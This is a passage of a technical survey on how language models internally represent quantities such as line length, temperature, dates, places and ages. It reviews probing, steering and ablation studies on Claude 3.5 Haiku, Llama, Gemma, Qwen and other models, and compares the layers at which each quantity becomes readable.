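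The heads in Haiku's first layer use the line break in a similar but cruder way. For about the first four tokens of a line, one of them attends almost entirely to the line break, and its output indicates a count of 5 to 20 characters. Further along, it spreads its attention over the last four to eight tokens. Once it no longer attends to the line break at all, its output indicates about 40 characters, or eight tokens of five characters each. It lowers this estimate if the tokens are short and raises it if they are long, using the lengths already contained in the tokens' starting vectors.

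Other heads switch at other distances from the line break, which bends the curve. The output of each first-layer head moves along a nearly straight line. If one head's output moves right over the first 20 characters and then stops, and another's moves up over the next 20, their sum moves right and then up. A single head could not produce this bend from inputs that lie on a straight line, because it only takes a weighted average of them.

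The five most important heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93. Eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97. The second-layer heads also use token lengths, but they start from the first layer's estimate. Gurnee and colleagues left the feed-forward parts out of this analysis because attention affects the count about four times as much, so the account is not quite complete.

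### Detecting the edge

The activation at each line-break token holds the length of the line it ends. Later attention heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, compare this length with the count at the current token. A head multiplies the current token's activation by one matrix to get a query, and an earlier token's activation by another to get a key. The head's attention to the earlier token depends on the dot product of the query and the key.

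If the model stored the count and the width as single numbers, this dot product would be an ordinary product, which can't show that they are nearly equal, but it can if they are stored as points on a circle. The table compares the two representations for a width of 50, with each character corresponding to 4 degrees on the circle.

| Count | Product with 50 | Dot product on the circle |
|---|---|---|
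| 40 | 2,000 | 0.77 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 1.00 |
| 60 | 3,000 | 0.77 |

The product of count and width keeps growing past the edge, but the dot product on the circle peaks where the count equals the width. For a width of 50, rotating all the counts forward by 20 degrees would move the peak to 45, so the head would respond five characters early. This circle repeats every 90 characters, so the model also needs a slower circle to tell 50 from 140.

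Haiku's boundary heads work on the same principle. In the residual stream, the direction for a count and the direction for a line width of the same value have a cosine of at most about 0.25. After a boundary head multiplies them by its two matrices, each count has a cosine of almost 1 with a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full, whatever the line width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern.

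One head can't determine the distance from the edge on its own, because its output can be nearly the same at two distances, such as 5 and 17 characters. Haiku uses about three heads at a time, with different offsets, which together produce a curve for the number of characters remaining. Two dimensions capture 92% of the curve's variance. Removing these dimensions again mainly harmed the prediction of line breaks, and substituting average activations from other distances changed the prediction for the aluminum prompt.

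Haiku's late layers represent the number of characters remaining in the line and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. On real text, this boundary ranked a place where the line should break above one where it shouldn't 91% of the time. Some of the errors come from Haiku's predictions of the next word.

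The account also led to a way of causing errors in the model's line-break predictions. Some of the heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attend to the characters "@@" in records of code changes, where they mark a new starting point. When Gurnee and colleagues put "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length, these heads attended to it, and this disrupted the prediction of a line break. The researchers tried 180 pairs of characters. Most lowered the probability of a break only moderately from 0.79. The few that lowered it a lot mostly came from code, and they also tended to draw attention away from the previous line break.

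They don't explain how Haiku combines the lengths of several earlier lines into one width, or how it handles words that span several tokens.

### Which open models predict the breaks

Haiku's weights are not public, so outsiders can't repeat these experiments on it. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) looked for the same structure in models that anyone can download. They wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and checked whether each model's most likely next token at the end of a line contained a line break.

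| Model | Breaks predicted |
|---|---|
| GPT-2, small to XL | 12–20% |
| Pythia 160M | 36% |
| Pythia 410M | 64% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 39% |
| Qwen3 1.7B and larger | 61–68% |
| Gemma 3 | 64–75% |
| Gemma 2 | 71–78% |

Size alone doesn't explain these results, since Pythia 410M did far better than the larger GPT-2 XL. Sinii and Balagansky suspect that the training text matters more, but they didn't vary it. They also measured accuracy only at places where a line should end, so predicting too many breaks wouldn't lower a model's score.

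Linear probes for the count reached an R² of 0.87 in Gemma 2 9B, 0.85 in Qwen3 8B and 0.79 in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.36 in GPT-2. They worked best at somewhat deeper layers in these models than in Haiku. Models with a higher R² didn't always predict line breaks better. Pythia 160M had a slightly higher R² than Pythia 410M (0.74 against 0.72) but predicted barely half as many breaks. Gemma 3 4B had an R² of only 0.49, although every Gemma 3 model tested predicted at least 64% of the breaks. This may be because R² reflects errors everywhere on the line, while only those near the edge affect the break.

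Using existing sparse autoencoders, Sinii and Balagansky found the tuning curves again in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Each feature's average strength rises and falls around a particular count, such as 62 for one feature in Llama and 69 for one in Gemma. The peaks of the 20 most position-sensitive features covered almost the whole line. GPT-2's features had less clean curves that more often peaked near the ends of the line. In Llama and Gemma, the directions of the selected features contained nearly the whole curve of average activations. These activation curves were also simpler than Haiku's, with three components covering 94% to 98% of the variance in every model except GPT-2.

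### What the replication left out

Sinii and Balagansky describe their probing as correlational. They didn't remove or change the count, and they didn't examine attention heads, so they couldn't say whether open models use the same method as Haiku to build the count or to compare it with the line width.

Sinii and Balagansky also used only one width. When every line has a limit of 150 characters, the number of characters remaining is always 150 minus the count, so a probe or a tuning curve can't show which of the two a model represents. In Llama, Qwen and Gemma 2, the helix made one turn in about 155 characters, which they note matches the width of the text. But PCA tends to produce waves that fit whatever range of values it is given, as it did when applied to years, so the match may reveal little about the model.

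Two later studies fill some of these gaps. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) found three attention heads in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct that track the distance to a target length. The study used requests for sentences with a given number of words, and lists of random strings of equal length. In the lists, the model stores each string's length at the mark that closes it. Replacing the activations at these marks with those from shorter strings made the model predict that the next string would end at about the shorter length. As in Haiku, the queries for positions and the keys for lengths lie on similar curves, and in two of the three heads they align best where position and length are equal. The tests didn't include wrapped prose, but they show that an open model uses the same kind of comparison.

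Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tested whether Llama 3.1 8B uses the curve on wrapped text. Removing the curve's three leading components raised the average error in placing a break from 7.6 to 22.5 characters at a width of 150, while removing three random directions had no effect. Random directions are a fairly weak control because they hold little of the variance. The test also didn't measure whether other predictions suffered, a check that Gurnee and colleagues had made. Removing three directions defined by probes, one for the count and two for its position on the circle, made little difference at widths up to 150. The model apparently depends more on other directions than on those from which probes can read the count well.

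Todd and colleagues also trained a small set of added weights to move the activations towards an ideal helix, without training the model on the correct breaks. Over all widths up to 300, this cut the average error from 13.5 to 7.3 characters, while ordinary training on the text cut it to 4.6. Using an evenly spaced straight line as the target instead of the helix cut it to 8.4, so most of the gain came from making the count more regular, and only about one character came from the bend. Even that gain may not come from the helix itself, because copying the improved helix coordinates into the original model lowered its error only to 12.9.

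The helix also fits only part of the range. It accounted for 69% of the variance in the probe-defined directions for counts from 20 to 150, but only 18% for counts from 20 to 300, because the activations don't make a second turn within those three dimensions.

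## Whether the model uses these structures

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, changing the character count represented in the activations changed the model's prediction of a line break. Most of the evidence about temperature, age, dates and places comes from reading activations without changing them, and a probe can detect a quantity that the rest of the model doesn't use.

### What an intervention can establish

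Suppose the temperature appears in two coordinates of an activation, and later layers use only the first. Probes with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both perfect, so you can't tell from their scores which coordinate the model uses. Adding 30 to the first coordinate makes the model describe a mild day as hot, while adding 30 to the second raises the second probe's reading by 30 but leaves the output unchanged. Unused information may well be common, since information stays in the residual stream by default.

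To find out what a model uses, researchers change an activation and see how the output changes. Steering moves the activation towards another value. Removing a subspace deletes the activation's components along a few chosen directions, while adding noise along those directions scrambles them. Researchers can also switch off a neuron, a unit in a layer's feed-forward part. Each neuron computes one number from a weighted sum of the activation. The layer then multiplies a fixed direction by that number and adds the result to the residual stream.

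An intervention that has no effect does little to show that the model doesn't use the quantity. In the example, the model uses the temperature, but deleting the second coordinate changes nothing. Deleting one coordinate might also change nothing if later layers could work from either. Later layers also sometimes counteract an edit, so Heinzerling and Inui applied their edits over a window instead of at a single point.

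If editing the activations changes the output, later computation depends on something the edit altered. That may not be the quantity, since a large enough change in almost any direction disrupts a model. The result is more convincing if the output moves in the right order and by a sensible amount, if equally large random changes have much less effect, and if unrelated predictions stay largely the same.

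### From "freezing" to "hot"

Bhalla and colleagues tested their temperature curve in Llama 3.1 8B with one sentence whose temperature was near the middle of the range. They added ", which is" to the sentence so that the model had to describe the weather. They divided the temperatures into five to ten bins and averaged the layer 19 activations in each, using enough principal components to cover 90% of the variance. They then moved the activation from one bin's average to the next in small steps, recording the probabilities of "freezing", "cold", "chilly", "nice", "warm", "hot" and "burning" at each step. For age, they added "They are" and recorded the probabilities of "young", "middle", "old" and "elderly".

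The probabilities changed smoothly and predictably along the path. The study shows this in plots, without effect sizes or a comparison with random shifts of the same length. The order in which words became more probable is still some evidence, because a random shift would be unlikely to favour colder words and then warmer ones.

The path was a shifted copy of the curve. At each step, Bhalla and colleagues added the difference between a bin's average and the average of the whole curve, but the starting sentence was not at that overall average. In the toy example with three temperatures, the middle point is (1, 0.5) and the overall average is (1, 0.17), so steering from 50 to 100 degrees would end at (2, 0.33) instead of (2, 0). The experiment on Haiku's line lengths avoided this shift by subtracting the average for the true count.

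As with age, the result shows that later layers use the value on the curve, but it doesn't show whether that value is a temperature or only a number. One could test this by taking the change in activations from "It costs 20 dollars" to "It costs 90 dollars" and adding it to the activations for the weather sentence. If "hot" became more likely, the model would be using the same code for numbers in weather and prices.

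### Moving Karl Popper's birth

This problem doesn't arise when a model recalls a birth year from a name, because the prompt contains no number to copy. Heinzerling and Inui edited the activations for names in Llama 2 13B along the directions they had found with partial least squares, one direction at a time. They scaled the edits so that the strongest, at −1 and 1, matched the extremes in their training data. The table shows some of the model's answers to questions about the birth year of the philosopher Karl Popper and the population of Zittau, a German town.

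| Strength of the edit | Popper, direction 1 | Popper, direction 5 | Popper, direction 6 | Zittau, direction 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1815 | 1880 | 1906 | 12,000 |
| −0.3 | 1883 | 1882 | 1902 | 25,000 |
| 0 (no edit) | 1902 | 1902 | 1902 | 40,000 |
| 0.3 | 1929 | 1929 | 1902 | 1.3 billion |
| 1 | 1941 | 2012 | 1929 | 7.5 billion |
| Spearman correlation | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.98 |

The answers mostly rise with the strength of the edit, which supports the claim that the model uses these directions. But along the first direction, the model's answer for Popper's birth year falls to 1619 at moderate negative strengths and then returns to the nineteenth century.

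No edit gave Zittau the population of a larger town, despite its near-perfect Spearman correlation of 0.98. The answer jumped from 40,000 to 1.3 billion, about the population of China, and then to 7.5 billion, about that of the world. The direction seems to represent something like "more" rather than a specific number of inhabitants. This fits the earlier finding that edits along the birth-year directions also changed answers about unrelated properties.

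### Steering release dates

Modell steered Llama 2 7B along the curve for the release dates of songs, films and books. The method adds a multiple of the curve's point for a target year to the activation at the last token of the title:

x → x + αφ(z)

Here x is the activation, φ(z) is the point on the curve for the year z, and the steering strength α was 100. Modell fitted a three-dimensional curve at each of the 32 layers and, at each layer, steered the activations for 1,400 works towards 70 years. An intervention succeeded to the extent that the model gave a year within two years of the target.

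Steering worked best at layer 8 or 14, depending on the decade of the work's release. Its effect dropped sharply after layer 15 and was gone by layer 20. Modell describes steering as having "some success", and the probabilities of the target years were often small. Except for targets in the 1950s, steering hardly affected the model's ability to answer with a year, so it didn't simply break the model.

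Probes can still read the release date from layer 20 onward, but changing it there has no effect. By then, attention has probably already copied the date from the title to the end of the prompt, where the model writes its answer. The copy left at the title would then be like the unused second coordinate in the example above.

Gurnee and Tegmark found single neurons that track dates. They looked for neurons whose input or output weights pointed in nearly the same direction as one of their probes. One neuron in layer 19 of Llama 2 7B had a correlation of 0.77 with release dates, although it was never explicitly trained to predict them. They then gave the model a title and its creator, followed by "was written in 19", and fixed the neuron's value at every token. Changing that value changed the decade the model predicted for a song, a film and a book.

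They also switched the neuron off and looked for the tokens in Wikipedia articles on which the model's loss rose most. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. The largest increase was 1.08, which divides this probability by about 3. Only two of the ten most affected tokens were digits of a year, and most of the others belonged to the titles of albums and songs. The neuron could still represent dates, since the date of a single helps to predict which album it came from, but it could also respond to something else about popular music that changes over time.

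### Place names, climates and Europe

Gurnee and Tegmark did the same with two neurons that track location, and these neurons had larger effects. For one of them, seven of the ten most affected tokens were codes from the Köppen system of climate types, such as "Aw" for tropical savanna, and two others were digits of average temperatures. In a sentence about a January average of 18 degrees, switching off the neuron made the correct second digit about seven times less likely. The model therefore seems to use information about a place's location to predict its weather.

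The other neuron mattered most in sentences such as a description of Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. "Europe" was the correct token in five of its ten cases. A neuron that only detected European places would also correlate with latitude and longitude, so this result doesn't answer the objection that the model has features for regions instead of a map. The ten cases were also the most extreme ones, so they don't show how much either neuron matters on average.

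Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, edited the representation of location itself in two small models, DeBERTa-v2 (1.5 billion weights) and GPT-Neo (1.3 billion). They trained probes to predict the coordinates of cities, then used the probes' gradients to work out how to change an activation so that the predicted position moved closer to the true one. These edits made the models better at naming a city's country as the next word, while edits in the opposite direction made them worse. Both kinds of edit had the same effects on a separate classifier that predicted the country from the last layer.

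This is evidence that later layers use something the probe detects, but it has the same weakness as the probe. If the probe adds up features for countries, then moving its prediction for Lyon towards the true position strengthens the feature for France and may weaken others. The model would then name the country more accurately without representing coordinates. Successful edits also add information about the correct answer that the model may not have had. A more decisive test would move a city within its country, say from the south of France to the north, and check whether the model's answers about its climate or neighbouring towns changed to match.

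Heinzerling and Inui later applied their edits to latitude and longitude. The edits change the coordinates the model outputs, but they don't show whether the model uses the same directions to answer other questions about a place.

### Why a straight path can skip the middle

Steering usually adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the activation, which moves it in a straight line. If the values lie on a curve, this line leaves the curve.

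The word-count account of years shows what can go wrong. In the idealised version, the vectors for two years have the dot product e^(−s), where s is the distance between the years and the range from 1700 to 2020 has length 2. Suppose the model scores each year by the dot product of its vector with the activation. Halfway along the straight line from 1700 to 2020, the score for a year at position x, with 1700 at −1 and 2020 at 1, is

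½(e^(−(1 + x)) + e^(−(1 − x)))

This comes to 0.57 for each of the two end years, 1700 and 2020, but only 0.37 for 1860, which is halfway between them. At every point on the line, one end year or the other has the highest score, so the top answer jumps directly from 1700 to 2020.

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) observed such jumps in Llama 3.1 8B and called them "teleportation". They used simple questions whose answers were weekdays, months, letters or ages, such as "Alice is 7, Bob is 5 years older. How old is Bob?" They averaged the layer 28 activations for each possible answer and drew a smooth curve through the averages. They drew a second curve through the model's normal outputs, treating each list of probabilities as a point in space. They then steered between every pair of answers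 in 50 steps, once in a straight line and once along the activation curve.

To measure how unnatural the resulting outputs were, they used the distance

−log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ)

where pᵢ is the probability of answer i after steering and qᵢ is its probability at the nearest point on the curve of normal outputs. It is 0 if the two are identical. The table shows this distance accumulated along the path, together with the correlation between distances in the activations and distances along the output curve.

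| Answers | Correlation, straight distance | Correlation, distance along the curve | Unnaturalness, straight path | Unnaturalness, curved path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 0.53 | 0.89 | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 0.71 | 0.999 | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 0.36 | 0.999 | 13.49 | 5.21 |

Probability moved steadily through neighbouring values on the curved path but jumped between distant values on the straight one. Around the middle of the straight path, some unrelated words became more likely than any of the values. Curved steering reduced unnaturalness by a factor of about 2.8 on average, but the curved paths for ages still scored worse than the straight ones for weekdays. Although the two aren't strictly comparable, because there are many more possible ages than weekdays, the outputs for ages were probably still noticeably unnatural.

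Wurgaft and colleagues also did the reverse, searching for activations that would make the output follow its normal curve. For weekdays, these activations matched the activation curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. For ages, the R² values were lower, at 0.47 for the curve and 0.24 for the line.

Some of this agreement is expected at layer 28 of 32, where the model has nearly finished computing its answer. Activations for similar answers should be close together there, whatever shape represented the quantity in earlier layers. Bob's age is also the result of an addition, so the curve could again represent numbers rather than ages.

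The method also works with surfaces. Wurgaft and colleagues gave the model long sequences of words that followed random walks on an invisible grid. The model inferred the grid's layout from these sequences. Steering along a fitted surface could change the position in one direction on the grid while hardly affecting it in the other. An equivalent test for real places would move a city's represented position north without moving it east.

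### A bell curve that widens

There can be side effects other than a jump. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn at random from a normal distribution (a bell curve). After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one closely matched the distribution. When the standard deviation was fixed at 100 and the mean varied from 300 to 700, the activations formed a curved line.

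Sarfati and colleagues tried to move the mean of the model's predictions from 300 to 500. The straight method took the difference between the average last-layer activations for means of 700 and 300 and added half of it. This moved the mean to 500 but spread the predictions much too widely. Following the curve moved the mean while keeping the spread close to 100. Another method, which interpolated between the weights of several probes, preserved the spread only for means between about 300 and 500.

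The widening isn't inevitable. After the last layer, the model only rescales the activation and computes one weighted sum per token to get that token's score. For an exact bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the score of the number x is, up to a constant,

(μx − x²/2) / σ²

Averaging the scores for means of 300 and 700 gives the same formula with a mean of 500 and an unchanged σ. The straight path would have worked perfectly if the model's scores followed this formula and the rescaling didn't interfere. But the model's distributions probably depart from bell curves in the tails, where it has to score numbers it would almost never predict. So whether a straight path causes harm depends on details of the model's output as well as on the quantity.

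### Noise in two dimensions

Tiblias and colleagues added random noise to the directions that their scaling method had linked to dates and times of day, rather than steering towards a particular value. They gave Llama 3.2 3B Instruct short texts about three people, with details such as their birthdays, and asked it to name the person who fitted a description. They added the noise in the first layer, at the last token of each date or time.

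Accuracy fell steadily as the noise increased, even when it affected only two of the activation's 3,072 dimensions. Equivalent noise in a random subspace had no detectable effect unless the subspace had at least 100 dimensions. The circle of dates at later tokens also became distorted, although later layers recovered some of its order.

This shows that the two dimensions hold information the model needs, but not that the circular arrangement matters. In "the 16th of January", the last token is "January", and in the first layer its activation still depends heavily on that word's starting vector. Noise along the directions that separate the months could make the model mistake January for another month, whether the months lay on a circle or in no order. Random subspaces are also a weak control, as they were in the line-break test on Llama. A stricter control would add noise along directions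 that are unrelated to dates but have as much variation.

Noise in later layers did less damage. Tiblias and colleagues suggest that the information has already spread to other tokens by then, which would also explain why Modell's steering stopped working.

In the models that did better than chance, accuracy tended to be higher where the activations fitted the best shape more closely (Spearman correlation 0.51). This is compatible with the shapes being useful, but a more capable model might have both a closer fit and better answers without one causing the other.

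### Failures that a probe could read but steering could not fix

Being able to read a direction in a model's activations doesn't mean that the direction can be used to control the model, and the clearest example comes from medicine. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) examines exam questions that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answered correctly in at least six of ten attempts but sometimes got wrong after a long chain of reasoning. Liu calls these failures "overthinking".

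A linear probe distinguished overthinking from other wrong answers with 71.6% accuracy, modestly better than the 66.7% from always choosing the more common type. It detected only 34% of the overthinking cases. Another probe distinguished overthinking from correct answers with 81.5% accuracy.

Liu then tried 29 versions of steering with fixed directions on 1,273 questions, varying the layers, the strengths and the method of choosing directions. None reliably raised accuracy. In one version, Liu identified the likely type of failure, such as overthinking or a gap in knowledge, and steered along the direction for that type. This changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.8 to 2.4. Steering along the direction for overthinking alone spoiled at least twice as many answers as it corrected. In the versions where Liu compared the answers one by one, between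 38% and 56% of them changed, so the interventions weren't too weak to matter. The same code successfully steered the model towards refusal, which makes a programming error unlikely.

| Intervention | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Steering along the direction for the detected type of failure | −0.2 |
| Steering along a direction shared by all types of failure | −12.1 |
| Removing the direction for overthinking | −3.6 |
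| Removing random directions (average of ten) | +0.3 |
| Editing with a small trained neural network | +2.8 |

The model seems to use the direction for overthinking when it answers questions, since removing it did more harm than removing random directions. Liu's preferred explanation for the failure to correct answers is that the direction overlaps heavily with others that the model needs for medical reasoning, so moving along it disturbs them too. The trained network, which can make a different change to each activation, corrected 140 answers but spoiled 104 others.

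Overthinking is also harder to steer than temperature. A change from 20 to 90 degrees means the same thing in any weather report, so one shift can work for all of them. But correcting a wrong answer means choosing option B in one question and option D in the next, and a fixed shift contains no information about which to choose. The result therefore casts little doubt on steering temperature or dates, but it does show that a good probe score is not enough to predict that steering will work, or even that stronger steering will help. In Liu's data, the probe's confidence about a question was uncorrelated with the effect of steering on it (−0.002).

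Predicting failures was still useful without steering. When Liu used a probe for correctness to select the 60% of test questions the model was most likely to answer correctly, accuracy on those questions was 5.5 points higher than on the full set.

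## Which layer holds which quantity, and what a peak shows

No published study appears to have fitted the same kind of probe to temperature, age and place at every layer of one model, so it isn't easy to compare where a model represents each one. Bhalla and colleagues studied all three in Llama 3.1 8B, but only at layer 19 of 32. Other researchers have gone through the layers one by one, but each with their own quantity, model and prompt.

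Probing studies usually report a layer profile, which plots a probe's held-out score against layer. The peak layer is the one with the highest score, and the onset layer is the first to reach a chosen fraction of that score, such as 95%.

### Profiles from different models

Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, gave four open models prompts such as "The description of sound of musical tone 261.63 Hz" and recorded the last token's activation at every layer. For each layer, they computed the cosine distance between the activations for every pair of tones, then correlated these distances with human judgments of how different the tones are. They did the same for colours (given as hex codes), tastes (given as names of substances) and emotions (given by name).

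Lei and Cooper (2025), in *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, asked Llama models for properties of 50 chemical elements, such as atomic number or group (the column of the periodic table), and fitted a linear probe for each property at each layer.

The table lists these results alongside others on places and dates (Gurnee and Tegmark), described locations (Chu and colleagues), temperature (*How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*), the characters in a line (Gurnee and colleagues; Sinii and Balagansky), and computed positions (An and colleagues).

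| Quantity | Model (layers) | Prompt | Token | Measure | Best layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place, dates | Llama 2 7B (32), 13B (40), 70B (80) | a name or headline | its last token | R², linear probe | rise through the first half, then a plateau | from about 50% |
| Element properties | three Llama models, including 3.1 70B (80) | "The atomic number of Mg is" | last | R², linear probe | middle layers, and again the last | middle and 100% |
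| Coordinates of a described location | GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen3.5 9B, Gemma 4 12B, all tuned on listings | a question asking for the coordinates | where the answer begins | error, nonlinear probe at five layers | near the last, in most settings | near 100% |
| Temperature | Gemma 2 2B (26) | texts about degrees or water | average of all tokens | agreement between degrees and water words | 5 (Celsius), 4 (Fahrenheit) | 19%, 15% |
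| Characters in a line | Claude 3.5 Haiku (not public) | wrapped prose | all tokens | R², linear probe | 0.985 after layer 1 | unknown |
| Characters in a line | Qwen3 8B (36) | wrapped web text | all tokens | R², linear probe | 5 | 14% |
| Characters in a line | Llama 3.1 8B (32) | same | same | same | 5 | 16% |
| Characters in a line | Pythia 160M (12), 410M (24) | same | same | same | 3, 6 | 25% |
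| Characters in a line | Gemma 2 9B (42) | same | same | same | 11 | 26% |
| Characters in a line | GPT-2 (12) | same | same | same | 6 | 50% |
| Characters in a line | Gemma 3 4B (34) | same | same | same | 18 | 53% |
| Position after a chain of relations, after a series of moves | Qwen2.5 7B Instruct (28) | a problem in English | not given in the main text | R², linear probe | 19, 20 | 68%, 71% |
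| Same | Llama 3 8B Instruct (32) | same | same | same | 25, 26 | 78%, 81% |
| Taste, pitch, colour, emotion | Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Gemma 7B, Qwen3 4B | a one-line request for a description | last | agreement with human judgements | middle layers, taste first and emotion last | middle |

Relative depth is the layer's number divided by the number of layers. Some researchers count layers from 0 and others from 1, which can shift the relative depth by 3 percentage points in a 32-layer model and 8 in a 12-layer model.

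### Flat profiles and weak ones

The temperature profile is so flat that its peak means little. The correlation between the two arrangements stays between 0.55 and 0.66 at all nine layers tested. Shuffled labels give correlations of 0.30 to 0.36, and subtracting the shuffled average at each layer changes which layer is best.

| Layer | Celsius | Margin over shuffled labels | Fahrenheit | Margin over shuffled labels |
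|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.32 |
| 15 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| 20 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.34 |

By this measure, the Celsius peak moves from layer 5 to layer 10, and the Fahrenheit peak from layer 4 to layer 20. But when Cowley and colleagues added the Fahrenheit vectors to Gemma's activations, the model mentioned the intended temperature most often at layer 10 and hardly ever at layer 20, where Fahrenheit stands out most from chance. These results don't show at which layer a probe could best read the degrees.

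For the number of characters in a line, Sinii and Balagansky found that none of their seven models peaked in the first two layers, and they contrast this with a very early peak in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But Haiku's R² of 0.985 was measured after layer 1 and may not be its peak. Haiku still reaches 95% of its peak by layer 1, wherever the peak is, because R² can't exceed 1 and 95% of the peak is therefore at most 0.95. The seven open models may also come close to their best scores well before the layers listed in the table.

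The two open models with the latest peaks, GPT-2 and Gemma 3 4B, also have the lowest R². In the five models that reach an R² of at least 0.7, which come from four families, the peak falls between 14% and 26% of the way through the model.

A layer can be listed as best even when no layer shows a signal. For the direction someone is facing after a series of turns, An and colleagues list layers 0 and 9 as the best for English problems, but R² is close to zero at every layer, so the peaks are just noise. They also list layer 31 for the base version of Qwen2.5 7B, which can't be right because the model has 28 layers. The results for the instruction-tuned models look sounder. For chains of relations, they peak at layer 19 or 20 in Qwen, whether the problem is in English, Chinese or Arabic, and between layers 22 and 25 in Llama.

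### Profiles that fall

An and colleagues found that the scores for computed positions drop sharply in the last layers. Singh and Chopra describe a similar rise and fall for perception and call the structure transient. Colour follows this pattern in the Llama and Gemma models, but in Qwen3 4B it partly recovers in the deeper layers before falling again. Emotion stays fairly strong after its peak. Taste peaks early and then fades, though its profile is the noisiest of the four.

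Agreement with human judgements can fall even when the model still holds the quantity. Suppose three tones have pitch coordinates of 1, 2 and 3, and a later layer adds a second coordinate of 0, 9 and 0. The lowest and highest tones, (1, 0) and (3, 0), point in the same direction, so their cosine distance is 0 and the distances don't follow pitch. A linear probe with weights (1, 0) still recovers the pitch perfectly. Fitting linear probes to the same activations would show whether the late layers remove the information or only add something larger to it.

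For the chemical elements, how much R² falls in the later layers can depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. When the prompt ended just before the answer, as in "The atomic number of Mg is", Lei and Cooper could still read the property well at the last layer. When they asked a full question, R² for an element's group fell in the later layers, most of all in the smaller models. The answer to a full question tends to begin with a word like "The", so the last token no longer needs to hold the number in those layers.

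Up to the middle layers, an element's group could be read as well from prompts that asked for its atomic number as from prompts that asked for its group. In later layers, the atomic-number prompts worked much less well. The model seems to retrieve several facts about an element at once and then keep mainly the one it is about to write.

This may explain why the two profiles for place differ. Gurnee and Tegmark gave the model only a place's name, which doesn't determine what comes next, and found a plateau. Chu and colleagues asked for the coordinates and probed the point where the model would start writing them. A late peak is expected there, because the last layers have to turn the location into digits. Their models had also been trained on location descriptions, so the two results don't show that described locations arise later than named ones.

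### Does depth follow the source of the quantity?

The layer at which a quantity becomes readable may depend on where the model gets it. A number in the prompt should be readable in very early layers. A fact recalled from a name should become readable later, because the model first has to recognise the name. A computed value should come later still, and one inferred from scattered hints in the context should come last.

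Places, dates and element properties fit this idea, since their scores rise over roughly the first half of the model. Gurnee and Tegmark cite earlier research on how models recall facts, which found that feed-forward blocks in the early and middle layers supply information about a subject, usually at the last token of its name. The same process could produce the rise for places.

Stated temperatures also fit this pattern, but the evidence is thin. The agreement is already substantial at layer 0, but the vectors average over all tokens, including the number itself, whose starting vector already identifies it. Pitch fits less well because the prompt states it in hertz, yet its structure is clearest only in the middle layers. However, the comparison with human hearing may depend on more than the number. A model could represent the value 261.63 early and compute only later how such a tone sounds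 relative to others.

The results for taste and emotion count against the idea. Prompts in both domains name the item directly, such as "quinine" or "afraid", yet taste peaks earliest of the four domains and emotion latest. Singh and Chopra suggest that simpler structures peak earlier, but this is only a possibility, given that there are just four domains and the profile for taste is noisy.

Computed quantities peak at different depths. The character count peaks about a fifth of the way through most open models that track it well, while computed positions peak between two thirds and four fifths. The difference may come from how many steps have to happen in sequence. A layer can't use its own output, so a step that depends on the result of another needs a later layer. The lengths of the tokens in a line are all available from the start, and attention can add them up in parallel. But when a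 point moves, turns and then moves again, the effect of the second move depends on the turn. In the chains of relations, the model also has to work out which statements connect the two objects before it can combine them.

Inferred quantities seem to appear in later layers, as the idea predicts. Probes for a chatbot user's age group generally became more accurate with depth, and in conversations with real people they beat simple baselines only in some of the later layers. Probe accuracy for described locations also peaked late, but this doesn't clearly support the idea because the prompt asked for the coordinates.

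The source of a quantity explains some of the differences, but the number of successive steps explains the computed cases better. Neither explanation has been tested fairly, because the model, token and question change along with the source. A fair test would use one model and one quantity. For age, the sentences could be "Ann is 70 years old.", "Ann was born in 1950 and it is now 2020." and "Ann retired a few years ago.", plus sentences that give only the name of a well-known person. Reading the activations at the full stop of each sentence would leave the source as the main difference. Adding the same question after each sentence would show how much the later layers depend on what the model has to write.

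### A peak at layer 20 and an onset at layer 12

Even a clean profile can give different answers depending on how we summarise it. Take an invented quantity with these scores:

| Layer | R² | Share of the peak | Typical error, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.700 | 77% | 0.55 |
| 12 | 0.880 | 97% | 0.35 |
| 16 | 0.905 | 99% | 0.31 |
| 20 | 0.911 | 100% | 0.30 |
| 24 | 0.909 | 99.8% | 0.30 |

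The probe's score peaks at 0.911 in layer 20. The 95% onset, the first layer where the score exceeds 95% of that peak (0.865), comes eight layers earlier, at layer 12. Most of the information that the probe can use is there by then.

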